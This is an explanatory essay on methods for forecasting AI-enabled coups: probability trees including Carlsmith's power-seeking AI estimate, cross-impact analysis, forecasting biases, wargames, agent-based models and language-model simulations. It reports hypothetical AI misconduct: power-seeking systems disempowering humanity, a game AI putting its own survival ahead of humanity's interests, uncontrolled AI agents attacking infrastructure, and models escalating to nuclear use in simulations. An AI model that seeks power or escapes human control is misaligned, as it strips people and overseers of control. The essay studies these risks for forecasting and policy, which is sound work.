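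If the events were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 3%. But a dominant project might leave the army with only one supplier, which would make concentrated control easier. Overseers would also find it harder to restrain someone with the best AI and an army. Suppose concentrated control has a 45% chance given a dominant project, and failed oversight has a 70% chance given both. The chance of all three is then 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.70, or about 9.5%.

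*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the multiplication rule doesn't require events to be independent. The 3% is wrong only because it uses overall probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones.

Events can be linked even if none of them influences the others, as with officers who share the same grievances. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rapid AI progress. If progress is rapid, the three probabilities are 50%, 40% and 60%. If it is slow, they are 10%, 10% and 20%. The averages are still 30%, 25% and 40%, but the chance that all three events happen is about 6%, twice what it would be if they were independent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles this by making the steps of a cyberattack depend on the same measures of AI ability. A coup forecaster could use the speed of AI progress in the same way.

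Even 9.5% is only the chance that the conditions for a coup coincide. Somebody would still have to attempt one and succeed. If, under those conditions, an attempt had a 10% chance of happening and a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of a successful coup by this route would be about 0.5%.

### A published model of AI risk

Davidson's 10% estimate for the United States came from a short chain of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a longer one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

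| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford to build, AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
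| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. Low and high estimates for each step gave results of about 1% and 40%, and his own central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

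The instability comes partly from the multiplication. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a result of 12%, and lowering them by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of the third step should be 40% or 50%.

The model doesn't cover AI-enabled coups, because Carlsmith left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. Someone could build a similar chain for coups, but its inputs would be just as uncertain.

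Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, developed a more elaborate method, tested mainly on cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a range of results. The team doesn't claim that the method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, so it would probably suit a sudden seizure of power better than an elected leader's gradual removal of checks.

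### Asking how events change each other's odds

A tree requires the forecaster to put events in order, but the events may influence each other. For example, concentrated control could weaken oversight, and weak oversight could let someone concentrate control. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to deal with such links. Turoff and Banuls (2011) explain that the method is meant for events that may happen only once, and so usually have no statistical record.

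The cross-impact method began as *Future*, a game that Gordon and Helmer designed for an aluminium company (Gordon, 1994, *Cross-Impact Method*). Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the chances of others. The events that had happened by the end made up a scenario. Gordon later helped turn the game into a computer program, and the US Central Intelligence Agency used the method to study the political future of Rhodesia.

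Experts first estimate each event's probability by a certain year. They then answer the same question about every pair of events, which is how likely one would be if the other happened. Their answers have to fit together. If the first estimates already allow for the other events, the probability of event 1 given event 2 must satisfy

[P(1) + P(2) − 1] / P(2) ≤ P(1 | 2) ≤ P(1) / P(2)

In the example, a dominant project has a 30% chance and concentrated control has a 25% chance overall, so the chance of concentrated control given a dominant project can't be more than 0.25/0.30, or about 83%. An expert who said 90% would be contradicting themselves, because the two events would then have a 27% chance of happening together, which is higher than the 25% chance of concentrated control.

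The 45% in the example passes this test, but the expert may not have noticed what it implies. If the overall figure stays at 25%, the chance of concentrated control without a dominant project must be only 16%. An expert who thinks that chance is 25% should raise the overall figure to 31%. Gordon considers finding such inconsistencies one of the main benefits of the method.

A computer then plays the game many times. It picks an event at random, decides by chance whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the other events, continuing until it has decided them all. Suppose the experts say that failed oversight, which has a 40% chance overall, would have a 50% chance given a dominant project and a 60% chance given concentrated control. In odds, these are 0.67, 1 and 1.5, so a dominant project multiplies the odds by 1.5 and concentrated control multiplies them by 2.25. If both happen, the odds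 become

0.67 × 1.5 × 2.25 ≈ 2.25

which is a probability of about 69%. This is close to the 70% in the example, though nobody asked the experts about the two events together. The calculation assumes that their effects are separate. If a dominant project weakened oversight only by making concentrated control more likely, the correct figure would be 60%.

Gordon accepts that important effects may involve three or more events, but asking about those combinations would require far more work. Judging pairs is already tedious, because ten events require 90 judgements and forty require 1,560. He also says nobody has proved that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

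Jackson and Lawton (1976) had misgivings about how analysts were using cross-impact analysis. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, they suggested that analysts could replace the simulation with calculated limits on the chance that several events all happen. If a forecaster knows only that the three events have probabilities of 30%, 25% and 40%, the chance of all three could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. The answer therefore depends mostly on the experts' views about how the events are linked.

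### Looking for combinations that hold together

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance analysis, published in 2006, does not use probabilities. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that analysts list a system's main variables and the possible states of each, then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other variables. A combination of states is consistent if, for every variable, the influences from the others favour its current state at least as much as any alternative.

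Suppose each of the three variables in the example has a dangerous state and a safe one. A variable in its dangerous state adds 2 points of pressure on each of the others to become dangerous, and one in its safe state subtracts 2. If there is a dominant project and concentrated control but oversight still works, oversight is under 4 points of pressure to fail, so the combination is inconsistent. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent, one with all three variables dangerous and one with all three safe.

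A government could learn from this result that a mixture of safe and dangerous conditions may not last, and that one change could start others. The method doesn't estimate how likely the consistent combinations are, so the government couldn't conclude that each outcome has a 50% chance. The analysis could also draw attention away from the most dangerous period. A leader who controlled the army while the courts still worked might act quickly, before either side's position weakened, but the analysis would discard that combination as inconsistent.

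Cross-impact balance analysis is most useful for checking whether a scenario contradicts itself. Climate researchers have used it to examine two sets of global scenarios. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains free software for it. A coup forecaster could use the method to choose which scenarios to include in a tree, but would need another source for the probabilities.

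### Why the shape of the tree matters

Splitting one route into more steps tends to lower the estimate. People are often reluctant to give a probability above about 80%, even when a step is almost certain given the earlier ones. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%. Carlsmith discusses this problem, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps and again got about 5%, but warned that he had become used to his six-step answer.

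People filling in a tree also find it difficult to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they tend to keep their present view at every step. Suppose a forecaster thinks a dominant project and concentrated control are both unlikely, but by 2038 both have happened. The forecaster should then doubt the view of politics that made those events seem unlikely, and that view probably also shaped their confidence in oversight.

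*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimated in two ways the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack succeeds from start to finish. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave 8.4%, while evidence about complete attacks gave 60%. The paper does not explain this sevenfold difference. Part of it may be due to progress in AI, because the step estimates date from 2025 and the evidence about complete attacks concerns a newer model. Coup forecasters cannot make a similar check because they have no complete AI-enabled coups to compare with their estimates.

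A tree can also make the risk look too low by treating a step as necessary when it isn't. A president might control machines from three competing suppliers, so a seizure of power doesn't require a dominant project. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for this kind of reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about its own calculation, where leaving out a branch means assuming that its probability is zero.

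In the example, suppose the chance of a successful coup is 5% if all three conditions coincide and 0.2% if they don't. The total is

0.095 × 5% + 0.905 × 0.2% ≈ 0.65%

More than a quarter of the risk comes from futures that the chain ignores.

People seldom notice such gaps. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that people judging diagrams of why a car might fail to start were quite insensitive to what a diagram left out. People also thought a cause was more important when the diagram split it into two branches. A panel that saw separate branches for a company's chief executive and its engineers, but only one for the head of state, might therefore overestimate the danger from companies.

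Listing more routes to a seizure of power tends to raise its estimated probability. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, argues that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. For example, people give death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" a higher probability than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced auditors more than doubled their estimate of a possibility when they saw it split into four equivalent ones. A panel might give a 2% chance to "a seizure of power using AI" and 5% to a list of vivid ways it could happen.

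The size and even the direction of this effect can vary. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probability estimates for two alternatives that covered every possibility sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less.

Splitting a route into more steps tends to lower the estimate and listing more routes tends to raise it, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Someone could get a low number by using a few long chains, or a high one by using many short ones. A panel could guard against this by having separate groups draw their own trees and by asking for the overall probability before showing anyone the steps. If the answers differed a lot, reporting the range would be more honest than reporting any one of them.

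### What can anyone check?

The final probability from a tree is as hard to check as any other forecast of a single catastrophe. Even for cyberattacks, which are common, Murray and colleagues say there is too little data linking harm to AI to test their models properly. But they point out that numbers at least make some errors visible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't change, its makers know they have to revise it.

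Some steps in a coup forecast will be settled within a few years. In a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find useful ones. It asked 21 AI experts, along with highly skilled generalist forecasters, which earlier events would be most informative about whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the four most informative events and how each would change the final probability.

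Forecasters can use a tree to check their own beliefs in the same way. If a dominant project emerged by 2030, the chance of all three conditions in the example should rise from 9.5% to 31.5%. A forecaster who would raise it only to 12% doesn't believe the numbers in the tree. But as with other warning signs, correctly predicting a dominant project wouldn't confirm the later steps, which have the least evidence.

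Scenario trees can be useful even if nobody trusts the final probability. Carlsmith mainly hoped that people would argue about his steps instead of his final number. Two people who put the risk of an AI-enabled coup at 1% and 10% could find out whether they disagree about technology, courts or ambition, then look for evidence on that point. Diagrams without numbers can also help. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin (2025) maps how six kinds of AI risk could lead to harm and where people could intervene, but admits that the pathways are incomplete. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to Chile's 1973 coup, because a secret plot can leave little time or warning for anyone to stop it.

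A tree can also compare policies, and some of these comparisons hold even if the inputs are far off. Suppose a law against one person controlling automated forces cut the chance of concentrated control, given a dominant project, from 45% to 15%. The chance of all three conditions would fall by two thirds, whether the chance of a dominant project was 10% or 60%. But if the risk outside the chain stayed at 0.2%, the total risk of a coup would fall by less than half, from about 0.65% to 0.35%. It would fall by even less if plotters blocked from one route switched to another.

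## What can wargames and computer simulations add?

A scenario tree contains only the routes its makers thought of. Wargames and simulations might reveal others, because the organizers set a starting point and then let the participants act. In a wargame, people play leaders, companies or armies. In an agent-based simulation, a computer runs many simple actors that follow fixed rules. More recently, researchers have used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play the roles.

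### Games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a board game about the race to build advanced AI. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

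Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, and divides its researchers among projects. Teams can keep their choices secret, and all of them commit before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

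Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most patterns in words rather than counts. Governments competed directly in "a large minority" of games, and often had to try to nationalize companies to do so. Superior cyber power was often decisive late in a game, but rarely ended one before anyone had built the most advanced AI. No team delayed deploying that AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game.

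These scenarios are mainly struggles between countries, but one pattern resembles Forethought's concern about executives with exclusive access. When the US government formed partnerships with AI companies, the companies often kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, while the government kept control of the armed forces. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

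The game is less informative about a president who tries to seize power. When an American team tried to nationalize a company, the facilitator usually made it pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. This takes for granted that Congress and the courts still work, but a forecaster of self-coups wants to know whether they would.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a game based on *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with a dozen players. One played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and another represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and a facilitator guided the story. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival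 ahead of humanity's interests.

One player has described two other sessions with opposite outcomes. In one, a competent and very worried US government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried one, but it had less computing power and influence to bargain with, so it couldn't persuade others to stop, and the AIs won easily.

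RAND, an American research organization, uses a shorter format. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which somebody attacks robots, vehicles and power systems across the United States. Ten or more players act as the president's senior national security advisers, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After discussing a response, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The second turn is the same whatever the players recommended in the first, so the exercise can't show whether their advice would have worked.

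RAND's format also rules out a self-coup, because no participant plays the president. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report comes closer to the subject. It covers 26 games about economic and social disruption that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. This shows what informed people fear, but none of these exercises provides a usable count of AI-enabled coups.

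### Why a count would not be a probability

Suppose someone designed a game about AI-enabled coups, and a player seized power in two of six runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate under those rules would run from 4% to 78%. Six runs is a realistic number, since Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, reported 52 runs across nine scenarios, or about six of each.

More runs would narrow the range, but only for how often seizures happen in the game. If a facilitator decides that a coup succeeds on a roll of 5 or 6, about a third of attempts will succeed, and if a 4 is also enough, about half will. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The share of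 such games that end in an invasion would partly reflect the moderator's beliefs about Taiwan.

Designers sometimes build in the result that they later observe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed their game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then reported that companies outpaced governments in most games. This suggests that players tend not to act early, even when many of them know the subject, but the designers chose the speed of the race. They also made the game's AI progress faster than they expected real AI to. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their forecasts, but that doesn't make the game's other assumptions correct.

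The runs aren't independent either. Three people facilitated all 43 games, and they also helped design the game, shared lessons as they went and co-wrote the review. They filled in a report form for only 17 games. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

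Different games can share assumptions too. The AI Futures Project's exercise uses the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario that earlier wargames helped shape. A session that resembles the scenario therefore does little to confirm it. *AGI animals wargame* describes a version adapted from the same exercise, which 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played in September 2025. If several such games ended in a seizure of power, they might all reflect one group's view of how AI will develop.

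Players also risk nothing if their coup fails, whereas Yoon received a life sentence after ordering troops into parliament. Games could therefore exaggerate how often leaders would attempt a coup. They could also understate it, since players who came to learn about AI safety may be less ambitious than people who reach high office. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

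### Simulated rebels and soldiers

Agent-based simulations avoid some of these problems, because a computer can run the same rules thousands of times without a facilitator. A well-known example is the model in Joshua Epstein's *Modeling Civil Violence* (2002). Simulated citizens and police officers move around a grid and see only what is nearby. Each citizen has a grievance, which depends on personal hardship, H, and the government's legitimacy, L, both between 0 and 1:

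grievance = H × (1 − L)

A citizen estimates the chance of arrest from the number of police and rebels in view:

chance of arrest = 1 − e^(−2.3 × police / rebels)

The citizen multiplies this chance by their risk aversion, and rebels if their grievance exceeds the product by more than 0.1. Police arrest a rebel they can see, who then spends time in jail.

A citizen with a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.5, under a government with a legitimacy of 0.8, has a grievance of 0.16. With ten rebels for each officer, the chance of arrest is about 21%, which gives a perceived risk of 0.10. Grievance exceeds risk by only 0.06, so the citizen stays quiet. With twenty rebels for each officer, the chance of arrest falls to about 11% and the perceived risk to 0.05. The difference is then 0.11, just enough for the citizen to rebel. Each new rebel makes rebellion safer for others, so the grid can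 stay calm for a long time before a sudden uprising.

Epstein varied how quickly legitimacy fell. When it fell in small steps from 0.9 to 0.2, there was little open rebellion, because the police arrested the few people who rebelled at each step. A sudden drop from 0.9 to only 0.7 caused a large outburst of rebellion. If real citizens behave similarly, a leader who removes checks gradually will meet less resistance than one who sends in the army overnight. Epstein also found that gradually cutting the number of police had little effect until a tipping point, after which rebellion broke out.

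The police in Epstein's model never refuse an order or change sides, so it is a poor model of a coup but a reasonable sketch of a state whose police are obedient machines. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* (Moro, 2016) adds an armed revolutionary organization. In that model, similar starting conditions could lead to a successful revolution, a failed one or a civil war, as in the Arab uprisings. But its government forces are also loyal.

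The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model was about riots, but it can also represent soldiers changing sides. Suppose an army has 100 units, and each joins a coup once a certain number of others have joined. The boldest unit needs none, the next needs one, and so on up to 99. The first unit joins, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 join. If the second unit needed two others instead of one, the coup would stop after a single unit, even though opinions in the army would be almost the same.

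If a machine that never joins replaces the unit that needed five others, the coup stops at five units. If it replaces the one that needed sixty, the coup reaches sixty. If, in the first case, plotters also control a machine that replaces the most reluctant unit and joins at the start, the coup continues past five and 99 units join. In the coordination game with private estimates, the result depended on what share of the force the machines made up. Here it depends on which units they replace, so a forecaster who knows only that an army is 10% automated lacks important information.

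These results are easy to work out by hand because the thresholds are so neat. A simulation would be useful for an army with scattered garrisons, false rumours, rival commanders and orders that arrive late. Its makers could check it against several patterns in past coups at once. About half of the simulated attempts should succeed, and senior officers should succeed more often than junior ones. If the makers set the rules using only coups before 1990 and then removed foreign sponsors, the number of attempts should fall by roughly as much as it did after 1990.

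Matching all of these would be impressive, but many different sets of rules might do so. Modellers would also need detailed cases showing which units joined and in what order. In Spain in 1981, one regional commander sent tanks into the streets of Valencia and the others stayed put, which looks like a cascade that stopped near the start. Testimony from the South Korean trials gives an unusually detailed record of who delayed which order. Even if a model reproduced both nights well, modellers would have no past case for checking how its machines behave.

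### Language models as players

Language models can produce a clever speech or a broken promise, which fixed rules can't. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system built by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies. Language models, people or a mixture of the two can handle every stage of a game, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. According to *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, In-Q-Tel and the CIA have since had people play alongside or against simulated characters, mainly to study how people and AI can work together.

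A forecaster could use such a system to run a coup scenario thousands of times at little cost. The results would be useful only if the models behaved like real officers and officials, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports on a test of three companies' models in simulated international crises. The models could reason about their opponents' thinking, but they often escalated, and most of the games involved nuclear explosions. Semafor cautions against applying the findings to the real world because the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation. The researchers also didn't use the companies' best models. The models differed in style, with Anthropic's Claude coming across as a "calculating hawk" and Google's Gemini as a "madman". This matters for forecasting. If forecasters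 ran a thousand coup simulations with each, they would get two precise estimates, but the difference between them would reflect the companies' training methods more than the likelihood of a coup.

*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes an Arctic wargame in which AI played the adversary. The institute found that the AI could make states behave too rationally and underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. This is a serious weakness for studying coups. For example, a simulation in which Yoon weighed the odds sensibly might not have predicted his declaration of martial law.

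*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, more directly compared how more than a hundred national security experts and teams of experts simulated by language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but they differed significantly in ways that varied with the language model. The simulated players agreed with each other too easily, and telling them that they were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made little difference. Coup plots depend on suspicion and disagreement, which the simulated players lacked.

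Soldiers in a coup also have to guess what other soldiers are guessing. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this kind of reasoning with a two-player game. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and receives that amount, but a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. People's answers show how many steps ahead they think. Nearly all the models failed to reproduce the spread of human answers. The reasons varied unpredictably and included the language of the instructions and the models' safety training.

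Newer models may do better, and a model given details of a particular general's career might imitate him well. But this is hard to check against past coups because language models were trained on accounts of them. A model that correctly predicts which Spanish commanders stayed loyal in 1981 may be repeating those accounts. A fair test needs coups that happened after the model's training ended, and only a few happen each year.

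### Finding gaps and rehearsing refusals

Wargames are better at finding possible events than at estimating how likely they are. In June 2020, the Transition Integrity Project gathered more than a hundred people, including former officials and campaign staff, to play out a disputed American election. In some of the games, players tried to have states send rival slates of electors to Congress. Trump's allies attempted a version of this a few months later. Models fitted to past military coups had no variable for this tactic.

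The games about AI have produced a few such details. In the session where the AIs won, a struggle broke out inside an American AI company, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. A forecaster drawing a scenario tree might include a branch for "the company" without asking which staff could change those instructions.

Running two versions of a game or simulation that differ in one respect can show which assumptions deserve more research. The two sessions that differed in which government was worried are a crude example, but each was run only once, so the players' skill could also explain the results. A computer simulation can isolate the effect of a single change much better.

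Smith and colleagues claim only that games such as RAND's help people explore a problem when they don't yet know how its parts are related. Players in all of RAND's four runs wanted to shut down some robots and vehicles without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could. CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped develop *Intelligence Rising*, describes the game as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers.

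Training may be the most practical use of wargames. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members in an AI crisis. In 2024 the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, used a scenario closer to a self-coup. It ran five exercises in which 175 Republicans, Democrats and independents imagined that an authoritarian had won the presidency, according to *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*.

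Nobody seems to have published a similar exercise about a leader with an automated army. Such an exercise could ask military lawyers, commanders and engineers what they would do if a president gave machines a disputed order, and who could stop the machines. By running one, a ministry could find out in an afternoon whether any of its staff could still delay an order, as South Korean staff did in 2024.
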